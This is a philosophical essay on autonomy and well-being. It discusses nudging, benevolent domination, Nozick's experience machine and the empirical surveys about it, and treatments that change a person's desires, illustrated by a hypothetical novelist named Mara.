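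Enoch thinks that full autonomy has the same structure. A choice must be the person's own to make, it must fit her deep commitments, and it must fit them because it was hers to make. When the man resists bacon at eye level, his choice, his commitment to keeping kosher and his resolve explain what he did. If the owner has moved the bacon, the man's choice still fits his commitments, but partly because of what the owner did, so it doesn't fully meet the third condition.

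On this account, a nudge can detract from autonomy without exploiting any irrationality. Schubert (2015) notes that many critics find nudges disrespectful because they deliberately use people's cognitive biases. Enoch considers a man who brings up holidays with his wife only after a good dinner, when she is more likely to agree with him. Even if she is usually too stubborn about holidays and reasons better after dinner, Enoch thinks the husband's timing may still detract from her autonomy.

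Defenders of nudging have a powerful reply, which Sunstein has often made. There is no neutral way to lay out a cafeteria, because the bacon has to go somewhere. Similarly, a pension form needs a default for people who leave the box blank. If a cafeteria owner refuses to nudge, his customers are still influenced by a layout that comes from chance or is chosen to make the most money. Since the layout will affect people anyway, defenders argue, it may as well help them do what they themselves want.

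Enoch agrees that there is no neutral layout. He answers that the "because" in his account concerns explanation, and that we can explain something well without mentioning every cause. We explain a fire by the match and take the oxygen for granted. If the bacon happens to be on a low shelf, we can usually take its position for granted too, but if the owner put it there to influence the man, we need to mention that. So a deliberate nudge detracts from autonomy more than an accidental layout with the same effect, although Enoch allows that the accidental layout may detract from it a little.

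This answer makes the man's autonomy depend, strangely, on why the food is arranged as it is. Imagine two cafeterias with the same layout, one planned to help him and the other determined by where the plug sockets are. He eats in each on alternate days, thinks the same thoughts and leaves the bacon. If the low shelf saves him some of the effort of self-control, it saves him the same amount in both. It is hard to believe that more of his life is his own doing on the days he eats in the unplanned cafeteria. The owner's intention seems to affect how the owner is treating him rather than how much of his life is his own doing. Enoch himself suggests that intentions may matter because autonomy is partly about how people relate to one another.

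So the defenders seem to be right that a nudge makes someone no less the author of their life than a chance arrangement with the same effect would. But it doesn't follow that anyone may nudge as they please, because the fact that no layout is neutral doesn't settle how one person may deliberately influence another.

Enoch's account also needs an addition to handle a simpler case. If you tell the man that his soup contains bacon and he puts it back, we have to mention your warning to explain what he did, but you have not reduced his autonomy at all. Enoch sensibly replies that information feeds into a person's reasoning, whereas a nudge arguably bypasses it. But this suggests that an influence's effect on autonomy depends in large part on whether it passes through the person's own assessment of reasons, and not only on whether we have to mention it to explain the choice.

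The loss from a single nudge may be very small. Enoch holds that nudging always detracts from autonomy to some extent, even when a sign at the cafeteria door announces it, but he thinks that whether it is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other. We expect more candour from a spouse than from a cafeteria. His view also has an awkward implication, which he considers: the owner could give the man a finer achievement by putting the bacon right in front of him. Enoch accepts that there may be some reason to do this, but thinks that other reasons can outweigh it, and that autonomy is mostly a by-product of pursuing other things and a poor thing to aim at.

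### The kindly master

If the owner's intentions bear more on how he treats the man than on how the man's life goes, the same may be true of benevolent control in general. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* examines this through the French film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness. She engineers a love affair, and persuades a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. Things mostly turn out well for these people, at least on the surface, but the paper maintains that they would still have a fair complaint against her.

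It explains the complaint with a "veto power" view, a version of the hybrid view of well-being. On this view, goods benefit a person only if she is willing to have them and to get them in the way she does. Someone looking for love may not want her friends to arrange it with a seating plan. If they overrule her, they cannot benefit her, so no benefit to her can offset any harm the interference does.

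The view goes too far, because it implies that if the experts save for Mara against her will, the money does her no good at seventy-five, when she is living on it. Even if the view were true, it would not explain her complaint, because a present can do you no good without wronging you. The paper also accuses manipulators of treating other people as playthings. That accusation is more convincing, and it could be true even when the people they manipulate really do benefit.

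Immanuel Kant made a similar complaint about governments. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he says that a paternal government would be the greatest despotism we can conceive. It would treat its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. The ruler would judge how they ought to be happy, and they would have to rely on his kindness for him to want them to be happy at all. Kant objects that such a government leaves its subjects without rights, not that it would make them miserable. His description of a ruler who judges how people ought to be happy fits strong paternalism better than it fits Valdman's committee, which lets people say what they want out of life. But people under the committee would also be relying on kindness, unless they could dismiss it.

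Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom on this kind of dependence. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this *domination*. He also thinks that one person can interfere with another without dominating him. In later work, he imagines that you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. If you demand it at once and he refuses, he interferes with you, but on terms that you set and can change.

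In practice, a kindly master usually both wrongs his slave and makes his life worse. People who depend on someone's goodwill learn to flatter him and keep their opinions to themselves, which plainly makes their lives worse. Without those effects, whether the slave's life is worse depends on how the master would respond to choices the slave never makes. If the master would have stopped him from marrying anyone but the woman he did marry, the slave had less choice than he thought, like the person in Wall's example whose choice turned out to be the only option. If choice has final value, the slave's life contained less of that value.

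Now suppose that the master would never have stopped the slave from doing anything. He has the legal power to interfere but no inclination to use it, and the slave never learns that he has a master. Every option that seemed open to the slave was open, and every decision he made took effect. It is hard to find anything in his life that is less his own doing than it would have been if he were free. His remaining complaint is that he is treated unjustly, and it would be just as serious if self-authorship had no value.

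Pugh borrows an example from David Archard of a much smaller wrong with the same structure. Someone puts a painless swab into another person's mouth without her consent. This violates her right to decide what happens to her body, even though it does not stop her from leading her life as she chooses and may not affect her life at all.

The reverse could be true of Mara's panel. If she can dismiss the experts at a day's notice, they do not dominate her, and if they also keep to the terms she agreed to, it is hard to see how they wrong her. But if she never dismisses them, after thirty years they will have made nearly every decision about her money and working hours, and she will have missed whatever good there is in making those decisions herself.

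## Experiences supplied by someone else

The machine in Mara's second offer would supply everything she saw, heard and felt, and nothing she seemed to do would have any effect outside it. It would give her the impression that she had written a novel that strangers admire and that she had a pension, whereas her experts would leave her with a real pension.

### Nozick's three machines

*The Experience Machine*, a short passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a user floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses her experiences for the next two years, drawing on a large library if she runs out of ideas. Once in the tank, she doesn't know that she is there. After two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her next two years of experiences. Everyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay outside for their sake. In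 Nozick's 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machine, and it runs for the rest of the user's life.

He expects people to refuse, and suggests three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, because there is no longer anything he is like. And we want to be open to a reality deeper than anything people could construct.

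Nozick then tries to improve the offer by adding a *transformation machine*, which would turn the user into any sort of person she would like to be, as long as she remained herself. Mara could become patient and generous and then climb into the tank. Nozick is sure that nobody would do this. He considers whether the problem is that her experiences would be unrelated to her new character, but rejects this explanation because the tank could be limited to experiences possible for someone of her sort. Mara would then have the experiences of a generous person, but with nobody to be generous to.

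Perhaps the user's life still lacks an effect on the world, so Nozick adds a *result machine*, which produces any real-world result the user would have produced. If Mara would have written a good novel, real readers will find it in the shops. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, combines the three devices in one example. One machine makes you a gifted doctor, another produces a cure for the common cold, and the tank gives you the experience of discovering it. People really do stop catching colds. Students have to decide whether this would be worth as much to you as training in medicine and finding the cure yourself.

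The most disturbing thing about the machines, for Nozick, is "their living of our lives for us", and he wonders whether it is a mistake to keep looking for functions to add. Perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, and no machine can do that for us. He says this may be connected with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge, but does not explain how. One plausible connection is that the result machine gets the right result in the wrong way. Much as the stopped clock in Enoch's example shows the right time, the novel in the shops is the one Mara would have written, but her writing did not produce it.

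### Reality, doing and authorship

"Living our lives ourselves, in contact with reality" combines at least three things that Mara might lose. She would lose contact with reality, since most of her beliefs about her life would be false. She would only seem to do things. And she might lose authorship, if her life no longer resulted from her own choices and judgement. We can vary the machine to see which of these matters.

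Suppose Mara designs her own programme, as the user does in Nozick's original case. She spends her ten hours writing out the next two years, including the chapter that goes badly and the reviewer who changes his mind. Nobody else directs her, and in one respect she has more control than people outside, whose experiences also depend on editors, the weather and luck. But once she is back in the tank, she decides nothing. When she seems to agonise over whether to give up teaching, her earlier self has already scripted both the agonising and the decision. Her earlier self therefore controls her for nearly all of her life. Nozick wrote in 1989 that a person on the machine would apparently make no choices, and that we want to actually choose, not merely appear to.

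Suppose a kind operator chooses the programme and happens to pick exactly the one the user would have written. She is just as cut off from the world as before and does just as little in it. The only difference is that she did not write the programme. People who dislike the machine may find this version worse, but it is hard to believe they would find it much worse. If that is right, their main objection to the machine can't be that someone else chooses what the user experiences.

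An operator could also leave Mara in the real world and control only her mood, as doctors can to some extent with patients who have electrodes in their brains. Every morning he sets it somewhat higher than it would have been. Her friends are real and she writes her own sentences, but she feels cheerful about her bad sentences. Nozick thinks we want our important emotions to fit the facts, so he could count this as a partial loss of contact with reality. She may also lose some authorship of her life, because people use their moods as evidence of how their lives are going. For example, a teacher who cannot feel miserable at work may never ask herself whether to leave.

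A simulation need not follow a script, either. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers describes a brain in a vat connected to a computer simulation of a world, with the brain's outputs feeding back into the simulation. In such a machine, what happened to Mara next would depend on her decisions. She could marry the wrong man or abandon the novel. If she finished it, she would have composed every sentence herself. The novel would exist even if her admirers did not, just as a novel on a hard drive exists before anyone has read it.

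| | Contact with reality | Doing things | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara scripts her own experiences | Almost none | None while the script runs | Of the script only |
| A kind operator scripts them | Almost none | None | Only of the decision to enter |
| A simulation responds to what she decides | Very little | Within the simulation | Most of it |
| A kind operator sets her mood | Nearly all of it | As before | Most of it |

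A person can lose nearly all contact with reality and still have a large part in making her life. Doing things is harder to separate from being the author of one's life, but the two are different. A conscript does a great deal but decides very little of it, while a paralysed person may run her life by telling other people what to do.

The machine Mara is offered guarantees that she will finish the book and hear it praised. That guarantee makes it so bad for her authorship, because a machine that let her compose her own sentences could not ensure that she would ever finish.

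### A Matrix with kind operators

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), people share a simulation. Machines have defeated humanity and keep most people in pods, drawing energy from their bodies while the people live what they take to be ordinary lives. In *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, Pryor considers what exactly is wrong with this. He wrote the essay for the film's official website, according to The Daily Princetonian's *What's so bad about living in the Matrix* (2003).

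Pryor first tries to show that people care about things they will never experience. He offers his students ten dollars if they will let their friends mock them behind their backs. A hypnotist will make them forget the bargain, and they will never find out about the mockery. At least 95 per cent turn the money down. Their refusal shows that they put some value on not being mocked, but because ten dollars is a small sum, it doesn't show how much. Pryor admits this, and he admits a similar limit to his view of the machine. He thinks people lose something by plugging in, but he can't say how bad the real world would have to be before plugging in was worth the loss.

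Pryor then looks for something that people in the Matrix would value but lack. They are presumably wrong about fundamental physics, but most of them would not mind much. A lack of real friends would be much worse. He thinks most people moving to a new colony would put up with extra cockroaches to have real friends there instead of perfect imitations with no inner life. This objection applies to Nozick's solitary tank, but most people in the Matrix have real friends, who are in pods of their own. Nozick thought that a shared illusion might be less objectionable than a private one, though he still objected to it.

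Pryor's own answer is that people in the Matrix have too little control over their future. The simulation always depicts the end of the twentieth century, so he supposes that the machines reset it from time to time. Someone inside could open a restaurant or become a famous actor, but any lasting social change would disappear at the next reset. The machines would probably also sabotage research that threatened them. This is a loss even for people born there. By "steak" they might mean only something in the simulation, in which case they have eaten plenty of it. But Pryor thinks that by "being in charge of our own lives" they mean the same thing as people outside, and that they lack this control.

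Pryor asks early in the essay whether it would help if the Matrix's operators were kind. He never answers directly, but most of his complaint concerns what the operators prevent, so on his account their restraint matters more than their kindness. Kind operators who reset the world every twenty years because they had found that people were happiest in 1999 would wipe out the same ambitions as unkind ones would. If the operators only kept the equipment running, people inside would have about as much control as people outside. Pryor says that a Matrix with real people in it and no enslavement might not be so bad.

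However, Pryor treats being in charge of one's life and being politically free as more or less the same thing. A woman who opens a restaurant in the Matrix may choose her trade, menu and business partner as freely as anyone outside does. She has no say in where her society is going, but most people outside have very little either. Like the slave with the kindly master, she may be treated unjustly and still be in charge of her life, except where the machines prevent her from doing things she might otherwise have done.

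### What people say they would choose

For decades, most philosophers assumed that people would refuse Nozick's machine and that this refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Dan Weijers found twenty-eight scholars who had said so in print. Researchers then began asking people what they would choose and changing the scenario.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned it round. Imagine that a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He apologises and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. Would you like to be unplugged? De Brigard's subjects were 72 American undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for the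 three versions of the story:

- Of those who learned nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality.
- When their real selves were in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent did.
- When their real selves were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

If he divided the students evenly, each version had 24 readers, and the first result was 13 people against 11. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the figure of 13 per cent without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was. We learn little from people preferring a pleasant illusion to prison, and Nozick had explicitly excluded comparisons with very bad alternatives. The other two results are more interesting, because if people cared only about contact with reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave.

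De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes some of the evidence for it. When researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, only about 10 per cent swapped when offered the chance. In another study, electricity customers chose between packages that traded reliability against price. Some already had a reliable, expensive supply and others a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the package they had, and only 6 per cent wanted the other group's. People also tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as equivalent gains. Nozick's offer asks them to give up their whole lives for something unfamiliar, so this bias would lead them to refuse even if they cared nothing for reality.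 De Brigard concludes that their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

But people may have reasons to keep their own lives that they don't have for keeping a mug. In Weijers's version of the reversed story, you visit reality and find that nearly all your friends and family are in machines or do not exist. Your biological father is there, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't the person you know as Dad. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's story. They may well be biased, but they may also be loyal to people they love and to plans they have spent years on. Wanting to continue a life because it is the one you have been making is not obviously irrational. The same attachment would explain why people refuse to enter the machine and why many refuse to leave it. Part of what De Brigard and Weijers call bias could therefore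 be concern for authorship of one's life, though we cannot determine how much from their results.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias. His samples were larger than De Brigard's but again consisted of students, from philosophy and marketing courses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84 per cent refused Nozick's original offer. About a third of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her time in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. In this version, 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers concludes that it gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

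In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr discusses findings that some people who would refuse to enter the machine themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. He found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people. The inconsistency could reflect bias in people's answers about themselves. But people often want comfort for others and something more ambitious for themselves, in which case their advice to the stranger leaves out something they value in their own lives.

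Changing the device also changes how many people accept it. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's general functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent the experience pill. Taking a pill is more familiar and less alarming than spending one's life in a tank. More importantly, someone who takes the experience pill still sees the world as it is and can still act in it. She gives up only the fit between her feelings and her circumstances, like Mara with her mood turned up. The higher acceptance may therefore partly reflect the value people put on reality and on doing things, but we can't separate this from their greater ease with pills. We also don't know why 47 per cent still refused the experience pill,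 though some may have wanted their feelings to fit the facts and others may just dislike drugs.

Another approach is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same. Rowland asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90 per cent chose the one in touch with reality. But they had no option to call the lives equal. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, criticise comparisons of this kind because choosing reality requires no sacrifice of pleasure, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it.

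De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another explanation for why people refuse to enter Nozick's tank, and points to users who find meaning in online worlds such as Second Life. These users show that a life can be worth something without much physical reality in it. But they deal with other people, and what happens to them depends on their decisions, so Second Life is much closer to a simulation that responds to its users than to Nozick's tank.

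None of these comparisons isolates authorship. De Brigard changed what awaited people outside, Weijers changed whose life was at stake, and Hindriks and Douven changed the device. A direct test would hold the experiences fixed and vary only who chose them, or compare a scripted machine with a responsive one that happened to produce the same experiences. Until then, a hedonist can fairly say that the surveys have weakened Nozick's case, but not that they show people don't care about running their own lives.

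### Kraut's defence of the inner life

Hedonists have other replies to Nozick. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that when we compare a real life with its perfect imitation, we prefer the real one because it does some good in the world. That would make the real life morally better without making it better for the person living it. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine, and that this desire therefore does not count against hedonism. But the origin of a desire does not determine what is worth having, and Silverstein's account of motivation is disputed.

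Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, gives up hedonism and defends what he thinks is right about it. His view, *experientialism*, is that many things are good for us, but all of them are experiences, and pleasure is only one element in them. Someone looking at a great painting is curious, puzzled and moved, and notices its colours, and all of this makes the experience good for him. If we got the pleasure of hearing an orchestra without the sound, most of us would feel cheated.

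This lets Kraut explain why some lives in the machine would be poor ones. He imagines a three-year-old who chooses to taste chocolate cake without interruption, and who makes the same choice every time she comes out. Her life is bad because her experience is so narrow, and it would be just as bad if the cake were real and never made her ill. He also imagines a man in the tank who seems to hear a perfect performance of Bach's sonatas for solo violin. Kraut thinks the man is no worse off for wrongly believing that a violinist is playing. People also spend much of their lives absorbed in novels, where they affect nothing and meet nobody real. Kraut says that if Nozick's argument implied that we should avoid such a life, something would have to be wrong with the argument.

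The examples of music and novels are persuasive, but most so when the machine supplies only the music or the text. The man in the tank recognises a phrase when it returns, and he may decide that the slow movement is too slow. Kraut's reader ponders what an author is saying and wonders whether to agree. Kraut says that the best lives exercise our mature cognitive, emotional and social powers. If the machine also produced the pondering and the judgement, it would be much less clear that anyone was exercising those powers. A reader at home has also chosen her book and can put it down.

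Kraut includes choosing and planning in a good inner life, but as an experientialist he has to mean the experience of choosing and planning. If a machine gave Mara a perfect impression of deciding what her heroine does next, she would have everything he counts as good in deciding it. His view conflicts most sharply here with the idea that authorship has final value. The Bach example does not help him, because people who listen to Bach are not trying to be the author of the music.

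Kraut admits that his defence is incomplete, and that he has not dealt with friends who betray us without our knowing. He therefore offers a fallback position, that even if some goods are not experiences, it might be that no amount of them is as valuable as a sufficient amount of good experience. The machine would then be a reasonable choice for anyone whose life outside it lacked enough good experience. Kraut supports a similar ranking, of a rich human life above an oyster's endless mild pleasure, by appealing to our experience of both kinds of good. But that method cannot rank good experience above authorship. Writing a novel and perfectly seeming to write one feel the same, so Mara could never learn from experience alone how much she would lose by exchanging one for the other.

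## Desires adjusted so that they are satisfied

Most of the complaints about the tank don't apply to the treatment in Mara's third offer. She would still teach real pupils and see real friends, and she would know exactly what her doctors had done. But she would have given up her wish to write in exchange for a stronger desire for her job, friends and quiet evenings.

### Two ways to satisfy a desire

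On the simplest desire theory, one life is better for a person than another if it has a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires. Mara can improve her balance by finishing the novel or by ceasing to want to finish it. The theory gives her no reason to prefer one method to the other, and after nine years the treatment seems more likely to work.

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a device that performs minor neurosurgery so that the patient wants everything that happens. Nozick's tank gives its user a false world that matches her desires, whereas this machine changes her desires to match the real world, so they really are satisfied. A desire theorist can complain that the tank's user never gets what she wants, but can't make that objection to the machine. The paper concludes that the machine is as serious a problem for desire theories as Nozick's is for hedonism, because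 it seems clear that nobody should enter it. A person who approves of everything has no motive to do anything, sinks into lethargy, and comes to want every injustice that occurs.

These are good reasons to stay out, but they depend on the word "everything". Mara would still object to injustice after her treatment, and she would still get up and go to work. Her offer is closer to a pill that the philosopher Richard Arneson discusses, which replaces a person's attachments with easily satisfied wants. In Dale Dorsey's version, a man dreams of Olympic-level achievement in sport and can expect mixed success. If he takes the pill, he will want only to be competent at shuffleboard, and he soon will be. He won't be lethargic or wicked, but Dorsey thinks it would be a terrible tragedy for him to be content with this.

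In a simpler example from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug and give you ample supplies of it. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, as long as you take the dose within an hour, and the rest of your life goes on as before. You would gain a strong, satisfied desire every day, but it is hard to believe you would be any better off. Similarly, Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red.

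Desire theorists have an answer to Parfit. Chris Heathwood, a leading defender of the theory, counts a desire only if the person is genuinely attracted to what they desire, and perhaps nobody is attracted to the drug in this sense. But Mara would be attracted to her evenings, so this answer does not apply to her.

A new desire can also benefit the person who acquires it. If a friend introduces you to a dish or a hobby that you come to love, she has probably done you some good. Someone who cares about almost nothing is missing a great deal, and a doctor who revived her interest in things would be helping her. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people to wish for things to happen as they do happen, which seems similar to what the desire machine does, but without surgery.

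Parfit's drug and Kate's pill only add a desire, whereas Mara's treatment also removes one. Most of the defences available to desire theorists work better for added desires than for removed ones.

### Barry's answer to Rawls

In 1982, John Rawls objected that anyone who accepts a desire-based theory of value must be ready to take on any new convictions and aims, and "even to abandon attachments and loyalties", if this promises more satisfaction overall. He called such people "bare persons". If Mara reasoned this way, her nine years on the novel would give her no reason to keep wanting to write it.

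Brian Barry replied in 1989 that Rawls had misunderstood what desire theorists value. They value satisfying the wants people actually have, and this doesn't commit them to producing as many satisfied wants as possible. Barry adapted Jan Narveson's remark about population, that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A desire theorist can likewise favour satisfying people's wants and be neutral about creating wants that will be satisfied.

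This fits a common view of what desires are. Someone whose belief doesn't match the world should change the belief, but someone whose desire doesn't match it has some reason to change the world. Altering the desire instead looks like cheating, like moving the target to where the arrow landed.

But it is difficult to say which wants a person "actually has" when she is about to acquire new ones. Suppose Mara has the treatment on Friday, and the next week her neighbour starts noisy building work that ruins her evenings. He has made things worse for her, and the fact that a surgeon gave her the wish for quiet doesn't excuse him. Now suppose that a friend knows about Friday's appointment and persuades the neighbour on Thursday to put off the work. She has done Mara a favour, although on Thursday Mara does not yet care much about quiet evenings. So Mara's new wants seem to count once she has them,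 and even before. But if satisfying those wants makes her life go better, it is hard to see why giving her wants that are already satisfied would not also do so.

A desire theorist could insist that only a person's present desires are relevant to her good. It would then be false on Thursday that quiet evenings will benefit Mara, but true on Saturday, even though both judgements would be about exactly the same life. The restriction also implies that saving for old age doesn't benefit a young woman who doesn't yet care about it. *The Desire Machine* points out that if we judged changes of desire only by our earlier desires, we would have to regret giving up what we wanted as children.

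Fehige's solution is more drastic. He thinks that a frustrated desire is bad for a person, and that satisfying it only cancels this badness and never adds anything good. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which a new desire is a debt and satisfying it pays off the debt. On this view, Parfit's drug and the red tree benefit nobody. But it also follows that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person living it than never having been born. Fehige accepts this, but few people would. His view also gives Mara an excellent reason to have the treatment, because it would rid her of her strongest frustrated desire.

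Dorsey suggests a way to refuse the pill without revising the theory of well-being. He thinks a person's reasons to promote her own good depend on what she wants independently of the choice she is making. The athlete wants sporting success, and the pill won't bring him any, so he has no such reason to take it. This avoids the problem with dates, because reasons already belong to particular people making decisions at particular times. But Dorsey allows that the pill may raise the athlete's well-being, so he has to say the athlete could be better off in a life his own good gives him no reason to choose. If it would be a tragedy for the athlete to be content with shuffleboard, the natural explanation is that he would be worse off.

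### Informed and autonomous desires

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. If Mara wants to drink from a glass because she doesn't know that it contains acid, drinking from it will not be good for her. This restriction does little to rule out tuning, because the treatment doesn't work by misleading anyone. Even if Mara knew every fact about the surgery, the novel and her evenings, she would still prefer the evenings after the treatment.

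*The Desire Machine* considers a different restriction, that a change of desire is rational only if it makes a person's desires more coherent. A coherent person, for instance, does not want both a thing and its opposite, and wants the means to her ends. Entering the machine would replace a person's desires wholesale rather than coherently extend them. But growing up does not coherently extend a person's earlier desires either, as the paper observes, and someone who wants nothing at all is coherent. Mara's treatment might even pass this test, since she already wants more rest and less guilt, and her wish to write conflicts with both.

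Parfit preferred to count only *global* desires, which concern a large part of one's life or one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicts, even if they would crave the drug each morning, and this global desire explains why his drug does not benefit them. Mara's wish to be a novelist is also a global desire. But a surgeon could replace it with a global desire for a quiet life, and we would again have to decide which desire should count.

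The remaining possibility is to count only autonomous desires, and to say that a desire isn't autonomous if it has the wrong kind of cause. Philosophers disagree about which causes are wrong, but if surgery is one of them, satisfying Mara's new desires would add nothing to her well-being.

An invented example shows why this is not enough. Suppose her satisfied desires for her job, friends and evenings add 6 to her well-being, and her wish to finish the novel, which will never come true, takes away 4. The treatment removes that wish and strengthens the others until satisfying them adds 11.

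| Desires that count | Without the treatment | With the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2 | 11 |
| Only those she has beforehand | 2 | 2 |
| Only frustrated ones, as Fehige proposes | −4 | 0 |
| All except those the surgery produced | 2 | 6 |

Excluding the artificial desires reduces the benefit of the treatment from 9 to 4, but Mara should still accept it. She gains the remaining 4 by losing a desire, and we can't disqualify a desire that no longer exists for having the wrong cause. To conclude that Mara should refuse, a theorist would have to keep counting her old wish against her after she has lost it, as the second row does. That wish was at least her own, but counting it would also imply that anyone who gradually loses interest in an unfinished project suffers a permanent loss, which seems too gloomy.

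### The fox and the grapes

People also adjust their desires without surgery. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. An *adaptive preference* is one that has shifted in this way, unnoticed, to fit the available options. Elster contrasts it with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately shapes her desires to suit the options she knows she has. He thinks that adaptive preferences threaten autonomy but that character planning need not.

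A preference is adaptive only if the person's ranking of the options has changed, so making do with second best isn't enough. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that a fox who gives up on grapes he can't reach and eats something less appealing, still convinced that the grapes are sweet, hasn't changed his ranking. He has adapted only if he would now turn down the grapes even if he could reach them. Similarly, a teenager who would love to compose but lacks the talent may sensibly become a philosopher. Her preference is adaptive if she comes to think she would choose philosophy even if she could compose great music.

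By this standard, Mara's treatment would give her the result of adaptation without the usual process. After it, she would decline a publisher's offer of an advance and a free year to write. She could ask for a milder treatment, because people can become content without changing what they prefer. Enoch cites Peter Railton's discussion of patients with permanent colostomies, who are happier than they had expected to be but would still prefer to live without a colostomy. A treatment could similarly make Mara cheerful about her unfinished novel while leaving her wish to write intact.

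The problem with the fox's new preference may be partly that he formed it for a bad reason. Usually, a good reason to want something is a fact about the thing, such as the sweetness of some grapes. The fox's reason concerns the benefit of having the preference, since he will suffer less if he doesn't want the grapes. Enoch compares this to wanting a saucer of mud because someone has offered you money to want it. Mara would have the treatment for the same kind of reason, because she would be happier if she wanted quiet evenings more. But Enoch thinks that forming a preference for such a reason makes it irrational in one respect without making it less autonomous. Changing one's preferences in this way may also be very sensible, especially for people who can't change their circumstances.

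Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the problem with adaptive preferences is *covert influence*. An influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only so long as she doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious. If they learned about the advertisements, they would either find another reason for wanting it or disown the craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Colburn thinks that someone whose commitments are explained in this way hasn't decided for herself what is valuable. Most of our desires have causes we never think about, such as the causes of hunger, but these would still work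 if we knew about them.

Enoch looks instead at injustice. He describes a woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wholeheartedly approves of doing this and feels no inner conflict. He thinks her preference is still not fully autonomous, because a social order that violates her rights has shaped it. The fox's preference does not have this defect, because nobody wronged him by growing grapes out of reach. It would have the same defect if Aesop had taken grapes that belonged to the fox and the fox had then stopped wanting them.

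### When the adjustment is open and kind

These diagnoses were meant for preferences that change without a person's knowledge or under oppression, but Mara knows about her treatment, and her surgeons wish her well.

As long as Mara chooses the treatment, it looks more like character planning than like sour grapes. Colburn considers someone who has tried and failed to change his character openly, and who then asks a master of covert preference change to do it. The techniques may be covert, but what matters is his decision to undergo them, which he makes openly. Colburn adds that character planning supports autonomy only if, on reflection, the person thinks well of the character she is aiming at. So it matters how much Mara decides. She chooses what to become if she asks the surgeons to make her love teaching and lose interest in writing, but she leaves that choice to them if she only asks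 them to make her content.

Now suppose the surgeons operate on Mara secretly, while she is in hospital for something else. Colburn's test may not rule this out. Learning why you are hungry doesn't stop you being hungry, and if the surgery is reliable, learning about it wouldn't stop Mara wanting her quiet evenings. The surgery would still be the reason she wanted them, so although it was secret, it wasn't covert in Colburn's sense. He could object to it on other grounds, since he claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, and leaves open whether that is enough. Still, because the test catches only techniques that depend on concealment, such as the cinema's, it misses any powerful enough to work without it.

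Enoch's account seems to do better here. Operating on someone without her consent is a grave injustice, even if the surgeons mean well. He says that if we improved someone's preferences by unjust means, the new preferences would be less than fully autonomous, however good their content. On this view, Mara's consent matters a great deal and the surgeons' kindness doesn't matter.

However, Enoch also has to deal with preferences that injustice causes only incidentally. In his example, a kidnapper locks someone for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. The captive comes to love playing it and keeps playing after his release. Enoch thinks this preference may be fully autonomous, because the injustice did not shape it in a way that would make it non-autonomous. For that, he suggests, the shaping has to be sensitive to the fact that the circumstances are unjust.

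Mara's secret surgery does not obviously meet this condition, because the same operation would have produced the same desires if she had agreed to it. A clear difference between her and the captive is that he came to love the piano by playing it, whereas nothing she noticed about her evenings made her want them more. That would also be true if she had acquired her new desires from an accidental blow to the head, which wrongs nobody, so the difference does not depend on injustice. Enoch allows that a preference can fall short of autonomy for several reasons, so he could add this one. But the injustice seems to explain why Mara has been wronged better than it explains why her new desires are not fully her own.

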